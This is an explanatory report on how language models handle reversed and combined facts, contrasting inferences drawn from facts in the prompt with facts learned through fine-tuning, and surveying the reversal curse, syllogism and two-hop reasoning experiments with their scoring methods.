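# Reversing and combining facts: what language models infer from their prompt and from their weights

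## What is the difference between a fact in the prompt and a fact in the weights?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. When it answers a question about a person or a film, the fact it needs can come from the prompt, which is the text a user submits, or from training, the earlier stage in which developers adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, to fit a large body of writing. The source makes little difference when the model only has to recall the fact, but it matters when the answer requires a small inference. Since 2023, researchers have found that a model with "A is B" in its prompt can usually say who B is, while the same model trained on "A is B" often cannot. They have also found that the model struggles to combine two trained facts into a third.

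### Tokens, weights and the context window

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to whole words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the". To produce a longer text, a program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

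A network's weights are the numbers inside it that determine these probabilities. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion weights. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the context changes. The context is the sequence of tokens that the model uses to make each prediction, including the prompt and whatever the model has generated so far. The context window is the maximum length of the context, which in current models is hundreds of thousands of tokens.

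Pretraining sets the weights. Developers pass trillions of tokens of text through the network, and at each position the network assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The training signal, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss at position *t* = −log P(token *t*+1 | tokens 1 to *t*)

The loss is about 0.8 if the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.44, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. This is called next-token prediction, and the model always predicts later text from earlier text. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. In the experiments that matter most here, it uses the same next-token objective.

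Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, the temporary values that the network computes while it processes the text, and leaves the weights unchanged. They still call the effect "in-context learning" because a model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, but whatever it learns this way is lost when the conversation ends. A fact in the weights persists across every later conversation, but the network can no longer process the sentence it was learned from, which remains only as a change in the weights.

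### One fact, given in two ways

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to invent a set of celebrities. One sentence about them, "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'," can illustrate both a fact in the prompt and a fact in the weights.

To give a model this fact in context, the experimenter writes the sentence into the prompt and then asks, "Who is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'?" The prompt ends with the opening words of an answer, and the model has to supply the name, which appears a few tokens earlier.

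The experimenter puts the fact in the weights by fine-tuning the model on it. Berglund and colleagues wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name before the description. One of them credits Barrington with a "virtual reality masterpiece". Each paraphrase was a separate training document of one short sentence, and no document mentioned two celebrities. After fine-tuning, they gave the model a new prompt containing only a question, in wording they had kept out of the training set. Nothing in that prompt links Barrington to the film, so any link must come from the weights.

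A forward question about a trained fact asks for whatever came second in the training sentence, and a reverse question asks for whatever came first. For "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", "Who is Daphne Barrington?" is a forward question and "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" is a reverse question. The labels depend on the order of the training text, not on whether the answer is a name. Berglund and colleagues also trained on sentences with the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". In that case, "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?" is the forward question.

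### Reversals, syllogisms and two-hop questions

A reversal is the step from "A is B" to "B is A". It is valid when "is" expresses identity, because identity is symmetric. This requires a description that fits exactly one person, so Berglund and colleagues wrote descriptions meant to pick out a unique individual. We cannot infer from "Daphne Barrington is a director" that any given director is Daphne Barrington. Comparisons can also be reversed, with a change of wording. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained models on statements about nonsense nouns, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". They then tested whether the models preferred "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the contradictory "glon are more dangerous than femp". The failure of models trained on "A is B" to answer reverse questions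 is called the reversal curse.

A syllogism is an inference from two premises that share a term. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply that all troff are yomp. The shared term, glon, does not appear in the conclusion. In the syllogism test by Lampinen and colleagues, the training example contained both premises, but the test prompt named only troff and yomp, and the model had to supply the relation between them.

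A two-hop question needs two facts joined by an entity that the question does not name. A standard example, from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), is the incomplete sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) use invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. In their example, Russ is married to Hay, Hay was born in a city called Showing, and the question is which city Russ's spouse was born in. The names are odd because the experimenters wanted each one to be a single token for the Llama 3 models.

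A model can attempt a two-hop question in two ways. It can write out the intermediate step, that Russ's spouse is Hay, before it gives the city, which researchers call a chain of thought. Or it can give the city at once, in which case any combining of the two facts has to happen inside the network, as latent reasoning. When the facts are in the weights, writing "Hay" puts the bridge entity in the context, so the model then only has to recall one trained fact. A correct answer after a chain of thought therefore shows that the model can recall each fact separately, but not that it can combine them without writing out the intermediate step.

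### Out-of-context reasoning

Drawing such inferences from training is called out-of-context reasoning. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, defined it as the ability to recall facts from training and use them at test time, even though the test prompt does not directly refer to them. They contrasted it with in-context learning. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, including the facts that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The correct reply is in German, though the prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German. The models failed after ordinary fine-tuning on the descriptions. When the researchers added many paraphrases of each description to the training data, the models succeeded on prompts that named the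 chatbot and partly succeeded on prompts that named only the company. Because of this result, the later reversal experiments trained on 30 wordings of each fact.

The term "out-of-context reasoning" has since acquired more than one meaning. Evans (2026), in the short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses it whenever a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning and the reasoning steps do not appear in the context window. In two of Evans's examples, a model immediately answers a question about who won the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born, and an arithmetic problem whose numbers are all in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, instead requires that the premises appear only in training and that the prompt ask for something that follows from them.

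The two definitions differ when a model combines facts from its prompt without writing out the steps. For example, the prompt might contain "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and the model might then name the city where Russ's spouse was born. Evans's definition counts this as out-of-context reasoning because the reasoning is hidden, but the definition by premises does not, because the facts are in the prompt. Comparing prompted facts with trained ones requires the definition by premises, so this report uses "out-of-context reasoning" to mean drawing an inference from trained facts that are absent from the prompt. "Latent reasoning" is a better label for hidden reasoning, wherever the facts come from.

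### How researchers score an inference

The most direct score is exact-match accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's answer matches the expected text. Berglund and colleagues measured it at temperature zero, where the model always outputs its most probable token, so random sampling did not affect the score. The score expected by chance depends on what the model has learned. Their test set had 30 names for each order of training sentence, so a model that had learned only the list of names and picked from it at random would score 3.3%. A model that had not learned the list would score close to zero. Exact match underrates long answers more than names, because a model can describe Barrington's film correctly in words that differ from the expected text.

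Exact match can miss partial learning. If training raised the probability of "Daphne Barrington" after a question about the film from one in a billion to one in a million, the model would still never output the name, and accuracy would stay at zero. Berglund and colleagues therefore also compared log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to a given answer. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable answer, and a natural log-probability of −10 corresponds to about one chance in 22,000. For each fact, they averaged the log-probability of the correct name over ten differently worded questions, then did the same for an incorrect name chosen at random. If the model has learned nothing in the reverse direction, the correct name should be no more probable than the random one, apart from noise. Two statistical tests checked whether the 30 averages for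 correct names differed from the 30 for random names. This comparison is much more sensitive than exact match, but with only 30 pairs it could still miss a very small effect.

Balesni and colleagues applied the same idea to two-hop questions. Throughout training, they compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled at random among the questions. If a model had begun to combine the facts, its loss would be lower on the right answers.

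Forced choice sits between these measures. The experimenter fixes a short list of possible answers, has the model assign a probability to each as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Jurafsky and Martin describe a simple use of the method, in which one judges whether a sentence is positive or negative by checking which of those two words the model finds likelier to come next. Lampinen and colleagues scored their models in this way and kept the options out of the prompt, which avoids handing the model the right answer as part of its context. Chance is one divided by the number of options:

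- 50% for the nonsense reversals, with two options
- about 17% for the syllogisms, with six
- 25% for the fictional celebrities, with the right name and three wrong ones

A forced-choice score can also fall well below chance. When Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the celebrity data, it scored near zero on reverse questions, where random guessing would have scored 25%. The model favored names that had appeared at the end of training sentences, whatever the question. A score that low reflects a strong habit learned from the word order in training, not just a lack of knowledge.

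### Why researchers invent the facts

Barrington is fictional so that a model cannot have learned about her before the experiment. Test questions that leak into training data inflate a model's score, a problem known as data contamination. This is hard to avoid when testing reversals, because writers often state the same fact in both orders. An article that introduces Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space may, a sentence later, begin with "the first woman in space" and go on to name her. A model that answers correctly in both directions may therefore have been trained in both. Berglund and colleagues also questioned models about real celebrities and their parents, but they treated the results as tentative because they did not know what the training data contained.

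Two-hop questions have the same weakness. Pretraining text may well state the answer to "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", in which case the model only needs to repeat it. Balesni and colleagues note that filtering such documents out of such a large corpus is notoriously difficult. With invented facts, the experimenter controls every sentence that mentions them and can also test the model before fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues did this and found scores near chance, as expected if nothing had leaked.

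Nonsense words such as "glon" may be harder for a model to handle than plausible names, so a poor score on invented facts could partly reflect the vocabulary. Fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences also differs greatly from pretraining on trillions of tokens, in which a real fact appears in many contexts and alongside many related facts. Balesni and colleagues warn that tests on real facts can show false successes because the model has memorized the answers, while artificial training can produce failures that would not occur in a model trained in the usual way.

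## What happens when a model is trained on a fact in one direction only?

The model learns to answer questions in the trained direction and, in the cleanest tests, learns nothing measurable in the other. Berglund and colleagues found this in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama-1, which are now several generations old. Two other groups reported the same asymmetry in August and September of that year, using different methods.

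### The fictional celebrities

The training set contained three groups of 30 invented facts. In the first group the name always came first, as in the sentence about Daphne Barrington. In the second the description always came first. Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, though never in the same document. The set had 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used for its group, for a total of 3,600 short documents. Berglund and colleagues never tested the model on the third group, which they included to show it that people state such facts in either order, hoping it would extend the pattern to the other 60.

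The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave these exact-match scores on questions it had not seen in training:

| Order of the training sentence | Trained direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because the expected answer is a whole description, and exact match underrates long answers. This doesn't explain the zero beside it, because the expected answer to those questions is a name.

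Berglund and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities of the right name and a random one. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 three times each, and statistical tests detected no difference in any of the 12 runs. The random name was slightly more probable on average in 11 of the runs, and the lowest p-value, 0.07, was for a difference that favored the wrong name. The random names came from the fine-tuning set, so some may have been names that the model had practiced giving as answers. Either way, there is no sign of even a reverse association too weak for the model to output the name. The same models could reverse a statement almost perfectly when it was in the prompt.

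### What did not help

Poor training settings can produce a negative result, so Berglund and colleagues tested many. They ran 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size (how far each update moves the weights, and how many documents it uses) on the smallest GPT-3, and 12 on a Llama-1 model with 7 billion weights. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero throughout. The design already included paraphrases and facts shown in both orders, which had not helped either.

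After training on a larger dataset, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases per fact (40,000 documents), the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. On name-first facts it scored only 9.8% even in the trained direction, perhaps because the wider variety of phrasings made an exact match less likely.

Another attempt used prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and instead adjusts a short run of numerical vectors placed before the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tuned Llama-1 this way on 30 wordings of the Barrington fact. They then measured the model's loss on reversed sentences, where Barrington's name followed the description of the film, and on sentences where her name followed an unrelated description. The loss was very similar in both cases, so the correct description made her name no easier to predict.

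Berglund and colleagues did not train on reversed versions of the tested facts, though they agreed with several readers who pointed out at the time that this would probably work. They had defined the curse as a model's failure to infer "B is A" without seeing any document in which B comes first. Supplying such documents avoids the problem without showing that a model can make the inference.

### Reversed instructions

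The effect does not depend on the word "is". Berglund and colleagues also trained Llama-1 models on instructions for answering questions, such as answering "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". One dataset used the form "Answer <question> with <answer>", and the other used "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". The two forms mean the same thing, but only the first puts the question before the answer, as at test time.

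Each dataset had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data contained both the instruction and an example of the question followed by its answer. Models given answer-first instructions were therefore trained on 1,000 pairs in both orders, with the answer first in the instruction and the question first in the example. The test used the remaining 100 pairs, for which the training data contained only the instruction.

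Models scored above 80% when trained on question-first instructions but below 7% when trained on answer-first instructions. Picking randomly from the trained answers would score less than 7%, but Berglund and colleagues attribute the result to chance because many of the answers were plausible replies to more than one question. Over 20 passes through the data, the answer-first models' accuracy fluctuated between 0 and 7%. This result is harder to explain away than the celebrity one, since a thousand demonstrations did not teach the models to use an instruction in reverse.

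### Real celebrities and their parents

GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it failed to name Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. To see how common this was, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they then asked it to name a child of each of these parents, it succeeded 33% of the time.

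People usually quote these figures, but they are weaker evidence than the fine-tuning results, partly because GPT-4's training data are unknown. Berglund and colleagues suspected that the training text mentions the celebrity before the parent more often than the reverse, but they could not check. Some of the 33% may be facts that appeared in both orders in the training text.

Privacy training is another possible cause. OpenAI may have fine-tuned GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, as most celebrities' parents are. The prompt also contained a sample exchange in which the correct reply was "I don't know". Berglund and colleagues therefore tested Llama-1 models without such fine-tuning. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training cannot be the whole explanation.

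The scoring also makes the 33% hard to interpret. A parent may have several children, and GPT-4 might name a sibling, so Berglund and colleagues asked each question ten times, with random sampling, and counted a success if any of the ten answers was right. This scoring is more generous than ordinary accuracy. The same paper also gives GPT-4's score on the reverse question as 28%, in a note under a graph that omits the model. Berglund and colleagues add that a slightly different prompt might raise the score. They also asked the reverse question only about pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. This overstates the gap if some of the forward answers were lucky.

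The reverse question may also be harder in itself. One reader remarked that "Tom Cruise" refers to one very famous person, whereas finding the right Mary Lee Pfeiffer means checking the children of everyone with that name. Another reader pointed out that Cruise's mother goes by more than one name, and Berglund and colleagues agreed that the example was not well chosen.

### Which training texts matter to a pretrained model

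In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights, without fine-tuning them on invented facts. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a given training text raises or lowers the probability of a given output, without retraining the model.

The researchers noticed the order effect by accident, while looking for the training texts that most influenced a model to complete "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". In the most influential texts, the office consistently came before the name. They then wrote test sentences about an invented country, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and estimated how much each would influence a model's tendency to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with that name.

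Rewording the sentence changed its influence little as long as the name came after the office. Putting the name first ("Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia") cut the influence sharply, though not to zero. Deleting the office from this reversed sentence left its influence unchanged, so the sentence had helped only by making the string "Zorald Pfaff" more familiar and had added nothing about who held the office. Sentences about gleem, an invented substance composed of "hydrogenium and oxium", showed the same pattern.

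Translation showed the same effect. When the 52-billion-weight model translated an English passage into Mandarin, the 100 most influential training texts were mostly English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. Grosse and colleagues swapped the order of the two languages in these texts and report that influence fell by at least a factor of ten. Their printed example shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English sentences after it added very little.

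These are estimates, and nobody trained a model on the Pfaff sentences to confirm them. Influence functions approximate the effect of a small change to the training data around the model's final weights. Grosse and colleagues warn that a model might still learn to generalize across word order through processes this approximation misses. Their work adds to the fine-tuning results by providing evidence that the asymmetry is also present in pretraining, and in a skill as general as translation.

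### Models trained from scratch

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small transformers from random starting weights on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so the models had no other source of facts. Each biography had six sentences giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. The name always came first, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

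They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Models trained on five differently worded and shuffled biographies of each person answered questions in the forward direction, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", with over 96% accuracy on average.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the reverse direction, which they call inverse search, with ten tasks. The easiest supplied all six attributes and asked only for the person's first name. Accuracy was close to zero; a random guess among the first names in use would be right about once in 400 times. They got the same result when they trained on biographies and questions together, and when they used up to five million people and larger models with Llama and Mistral architectures.

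The celebrity experiment left open the possibility that Berglund's models had stored the link but did not recognize what a reverse question required, because they had never practiced answering such questions about similar facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had practiced reverse questions on 50,000 people, with the correct answers supplied, and still could not answer them for the rest. Accuracy improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the first mention of the name, and they note that the question is then no longer a reverse one.

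Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on texts that must have appeared many times in both models' training data. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. With the Bible, however, GPT-4 could often give the verse before a quoted one by writing down the quoted verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. Verse numbers appear both before and after their verses, so GPT-4 recalled both the number and the preceding verse in the forward direction. Allen-Zhu and Li treat the GPT-4 results only as illustrations because they could not inspect its training data.

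### Later models

The failure has persisted in models released after 2023. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral on the same fictional celebrities. They scored each answer by the share of the expected words it contained. On name-first facts, the six models they report in detail scored between 91.5% and 97.4% in the trained direction and between 0.3% and 3.9% in reverse. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights showed the same pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li found GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failing on individual examples in May 2024. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) again reported reverse accuracy far below forward accuracy in a controlled setting. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found across four benchmarks that a model can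 answer a reversed question with an entity only if training required it to predict that entity.

The best recent evidence on commercial models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In reverse questions, the model had to name the entity that came first in the Wikipedia passage. The study counted only facts that a model could complete when shown the original passage up to the missing entity. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning first, it recalled 82.9% of these facts in the forward direction and 74% in reverse. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

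This gap is much smaller than in 2023, but the two kinds of test are not comparable. A fact on Wikipedia usually appears elsewhere on the web, often in the other order, so we can't infer from GPT-5's 74% how it would do with a fact that its training data stated one way only.

### A failure of logic or of retrieval?

In the first version of their abstract, Berglund and colleagues wrote that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction". Identity is symmetric, so a model that does not get from "A is B" to "B is A" seems to be missing something elementary. The abstract published in 2024 omits the phrase, and they had already called the logical framing a simplification in the original introduction. Language models learn to predict what people would write, which need not be true, so a model could in principle have inferred "B is A" and still not output it. Berglund and colleagues preferred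 to call the result a failure of meta-learning, meaning that the model does not pick up a regularity in its own training data. When a text states "A is B", "B is A" is likely to appear as well, so a good learner would raise its probability.

When they posted the introduction on the online forum LessWrong, several readers objected that "is" often expresses something other than identity, as in "the apple is red". One reader argued that a model has to learn case by case which relations can be reversed, and that storing facts in one direction may be sensible. The authors replied that even if the model was unsure whether the relation could be reversed, the right name should have become somewhat more probable, and it had not.

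That reply is convincing for the invented celebrities, whose descriptions were meant to be unique.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) calls "A is B" a misleading shorthand and instead defines the reversal task by a relation and its inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* compares symmetric relations, which read the same both ways, with relations that need a different word in reverse. Models failed about equally on both. If the difficulty were in working out the inverse, models should have done better on the symmetric relations.

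Another challenge came from a blog post whose author fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on an invented fact about Tom Cruise and found that the model could answer the reversed question. The author attributed this partly to training on the whole sentence instead of only its second half. Berglund and colleagues answered that they too had trained on whole sentences, and that training on a single name may simply make the model say "Tom Cruise" more often, whatever the question. The method reportedly did not work for the fictional composer Uriah Hawthorne.

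Other readers doubted that the failure mattered. They argued that if people cared who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, they would write about it, and models would learn the fact in that direction. One author agreed about common knowledge but not about new research, where an important fact may have appeared only once or twice.

The evidence for a retrieval failure comes mostly from multiple-choice tests. Lin and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models a description and four possible names. On name-first facts, the models picked the right name 65% to 78% of the time (chance is 25%), although they could hardly ever produce it without the options. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models understand the equivalence but are bad at recalling it backwards. Calderon and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their 13 models, which did no worse on reverse questions than on forward ones in multiple-choice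 form.

A simpler reading of these scores is that a model can start from each of the four names in the prompt, recall its description in the trained direction and see which one matches. Lin and colleagues' results on description-first facts fit this reading. The models could produce the name from the description almost perfectly, yet they scored 22% to 31% on multiple-choice questions, about what guessing would give. Starting from the names does not work for those facts, because the name came second in training. When the researchers asked the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact nearly always began with a name.

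"Retrieval" is still the better word, since the same models can easily reverse a sentence in the prompt. But it can suggest that the weights contain the reverse link and the model just has difficulty accessing it, and the controlled experiments give little support to that. The right name became no more probable in Berglund's tests, and practice on 50,000 people did not enable the models to produce it in Allen-Zhu and Li's.

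## Do models draw the same inferences when the facts are in the prompt?

Usually they do. A model that cannot reverse a fact in its weights can nearly always reverse it when the fact is in the prompt, and it also combines facts better from the prompt than from its weights. The advantage shrinks when the prompt is long and full of unfamiliar words, and models also do poorly with prompted facts when they must infer an unstated structure.

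### One fact at a time

Berglund and colleagues ran the simplest version of this test on GPT-3. Each prompt began with three worked examples and their correct answers, then gave one fact, a question in the other direction and the opening words of an answer, as in the Daphne Barrington example.

With the facts in the prompt, three of the four model sizes reversed every one, whichever half came first. The smallest model, with 350 million weights, missed one of the 30 description-first facts and reversed all the others. When the largest model had learned the facts through fine-tuning instead, it almost never reversed them.

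The prompted test was very easy, though. Each prompt contained only one relevant fact, so the answer was always the half of that sentence that the question left out. After three demonstrations, a model could succeed by copying that half, whereas the fine-tuned models had to pick the right celebrity from the 90 in their training data. The result shows that GPT-3 could understand the questions and produce the unfamiliar names, but not how a model would perform with the whole training set in its prompt, which would be closer to fine-tuning.

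### The same data in the prompt or in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues made that closer comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They fine-tuned one version of the model on a dataset and put the dataset's documents in the prompt of another version without this training. They tested both versions on the same forced-choice questions.

The first dataset was Berglund's fictional celebrities. With the whole dataset in the prompt, Gemini almost always picked the right name for a description. The prompt contained dozens of celebrities, each described many times, so copying the nearest name would not have worked. This makes the result stronger evidence than GPT-3's scores on one fact at a time.

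The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it favored names it had practiced producing. The test questions concerned celebrities whose names had always come before the description in training. For a second group of celebrities, some training sentences put the name first and others put the description first, so the model practiced producing only the second group's names after a description. Each question offered the right name, from the first group, and three wrong names chosen at random, and the model favored any wrong names that came from the second group.

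A rough calculation shows how this habit could push the score so low. There were 60 celebrities in two groups of 30. If the researchers drew the three wrong names at random from the other 59, at least one practiced name would appear in about 89% of the questions, and the model would get all of those wrong. If it guessed on the remaining 11%, it would score about 3% overall.

The near-zero score therefore provides little evidence about whether the weights hold a weak reverse link. Berglund's comparison of log-probabilities is still better evidence.

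In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, a follow-up with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) reduced this bias. They added training examples in which the model had to output a random name from the dataset, so it practiced producing the names without learning which description went with which. They also had the model generate its answer, whereas the earlier study had only compared the probabilities of fixed options. They then trained one version to reason at length before answering, by proposing a name and checking it against what it could recall. This version did well above chance on the reversed questions, but well below the model that had the facts in its prompt.

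### Comparisons between nonsense nouns

The second dataset contained 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", built from 28 comparison words. Each comparison appeared in ten training examples with different opening phrases, such as "Did you know that".

The two options in each test question differ only in the comparison, such as "less" or "more" dangerous, so a model can't choose between them by favoring names it has practiced. Prompting still beat plain fine-tuning, but by less than on the celebrity dataset. The prompted model also scored lower here than on the celebrities, and Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the nonsense words were the cause.

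### Syllogisms, and how word association can fake them

The third dataset had 69 training examples, each with two premises. One example states that all glon are yomp and that all troff are glon. The model has to pick the correct statement about troff and yomp from six options, which use "all", "some" or "no" in each direction.

Every troff is a glon by the second premise, and every glon is a yomp by the first, so all troff are yomp. The converse, that all yomp are troff, does not follow, because there may be yomp that are not glon. "Some troff are yomp" follows if any troff exist, but it is weaker, and the scoring counts only "All troff are yomp" as correct.

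The fine-tuned model scored above chance on this dataset, but Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word association may explain part of the result. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might assign a higher probability to "All X include Z" because it associates X with Y and Y with Z. That conclusion is valid, so the model would be scored as correct without having made a logical inference.

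The trick fails for most other forms. With "some" in place of "all", the same chain of associations leads from "Some women are doctors" and "Some doctors are men" to the false conclusion that some women are men. The trick can also fail when both premises use "all". From "All whales are mammals" and "All whales are sea animals", we can conclude that some sea animals are mammals, but a model that carried over the word "all" would wrongly conclude that all sea animals are mammals.

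Gemini did much better with the training set in the prompt than after fine-tuning on it. This fits the idea that the prompted model used the premises while the fine-tuned model relied on association. The researchers did not test this idea directly, for instance by reporting separate scores for the forms that association can and cannot solve.

### A connected body of facts

The celebrity, comparison and syllogism datasets consist of isolated facts, whereas real knowledge is interconnected. Lampinen and colleagues therefore built a fourth dataset from a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations. They replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with invented words of four or five letters, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The training set consisted of 2,200 documents of 4 to 20 sentences, somewhat like Wikipedia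 articles, along with some questions and answers.

If the right answer was "gruds are rony", a wrong option might be "gruds are zept", where "zept" was true of another category in the dataset. A model therefore could not find the answer just by picking the option with familiar words.

| Test | What the training documents contain | What the model has to recognize | Advantage of prompting over plain fine-tuning |
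|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Gruds are a type of abmes | The same fact in other words, in the same direction | Some |
| Reversal | Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds | Larger |
| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes; abmes are rony | Gruds are rony | Larger |
| Category holdout | Only a category's parent | Whatever follows from belonging to that parent | Minimal |

The prompted model did somewhat better even on rephrased facts, which require no inference. Part of the gap on the harder tests may therefore come from differences in recall, since a model cannot reverse or combine a fact it has not learned well.

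This dataset also produced an exception to the reversal curse: Gemini did better than chance on reversals after ordinary fine-tuning, with no reversed sentences added. Lampinen and colleagues think that other facts in the training set may have given it another route to the answer. For example, the documents might state that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, and the test might be whether eagles are a type of bird. Wings don't prove that an eagle is a bird, since bats have them too, but they make "bird" likelier than the other options, and a slight preference is enough when the model has to pick one.

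Chaudhry and colleagues later distinguished strict reversals, which a model can answer only by inverting the trained fact, from non-strict ones, which it could also deduce from other facts. Their model that reasoned before answering did much better than augmented fine-tuning (described below) on non-strict reversals, but far worse than the prompted model on strict ones. Berglund's celebrities are strict cases, because each description appears with one name and nothing else connects them. Gemini probably scored above chance after fine-tuning because it could sometimes deduce the answer from the surrounding facts, so its score isn't evidence that it had learned to invert a fact.

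### Procedures learned from examples

In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues used a procedure instead of facts. They invented an operation, similar to taking a derivative, that turns 35^x into x^35 and sin(x) into meep(x). For a product of two expressions u and v, with transformed versions du and dv, the result is v·u + du·dv, so 35^x · sin(x) becomes sin(x) · 35^x + x^35 · meep(x). The model got a few worked examples, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and then had to transform new combinations.

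Prompting generally scored higher than fine-tuning when there were few examples. Adding more examples barely changed prompting's score, but the fine-tuned model kept improving, so fine-tuning did worse here partly because it needs more data. More data did not help with reversal in Berglund's models, which still scored zero when the number of paraphrases of each fact rose from 30 to 100.

### From reversals to other questions

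Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that reversal is one case of a wider pattern. Suppose a training document contains "Plato taught Aristotle", then the question "Who did Plato teach?" and its answer. Training gives the model practice with that question but not with "Who taught Aristotle?", so the answer to the second question stays latent even though it is in the document. They claim that training on one question about a document will not in general teach a model to answer a different one, even if the model could answer both with the document in its prompt. Other examples of latent information are answers that need several facts, or answers in another language.

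If this is right, putting the document back in the prompt should restore the missing inference. When the researchers gave a model an "oracle" retrieval system that always adds the relevant past example to the context, it did better on many of the tests that training alone had left unsolved. A real search system would sometimes fetch the wrong document, so the result shows how much retrieval could help at best. The model also had to learn to use the retrieved text, which depended on training examples that rewarded drawing on earlier parts of the same text.

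### Writing the inferences into the training data

Augmented fine-tuning shows that a model can store the missing conclusions in its weights and use them once the training text spells them out. Lampinen and colleagues gave a language model the training data in its prompt, had it write out what followed, and then fine-tuned Gemini on the original data plus these inferences. One of their prompts asked for rephrasings and reversals of a single sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" would yield "zax are shorter than trillips". Another included the whole dataset and asked what followed from one document combined with the rest. After this training, Gemini did about as well on the celebrity reversals as it had with the data in its prompt, and even better on the nonsense comparisons and syllogisms. These results don't mean that the model has learned to reverse facts for itself. Chaudhry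 and colleagues suspect that some of the generated sentences matched the test questions. When they tested on a second dataset, for which they had generated no inferences, augmentation brought no measurable improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. *Latent learning* points out that someone also has to guess in advance which inferences a future question will need.

### Where prompting falls short

Category holdouts were hard for every method. The training documents gave only a category's parent, and the model had to infer the rest. This is like learning only that a whippet is a dog and having to conclude that whippets are warm-blooded. The prompted model did barely better than the fine-tuned one.

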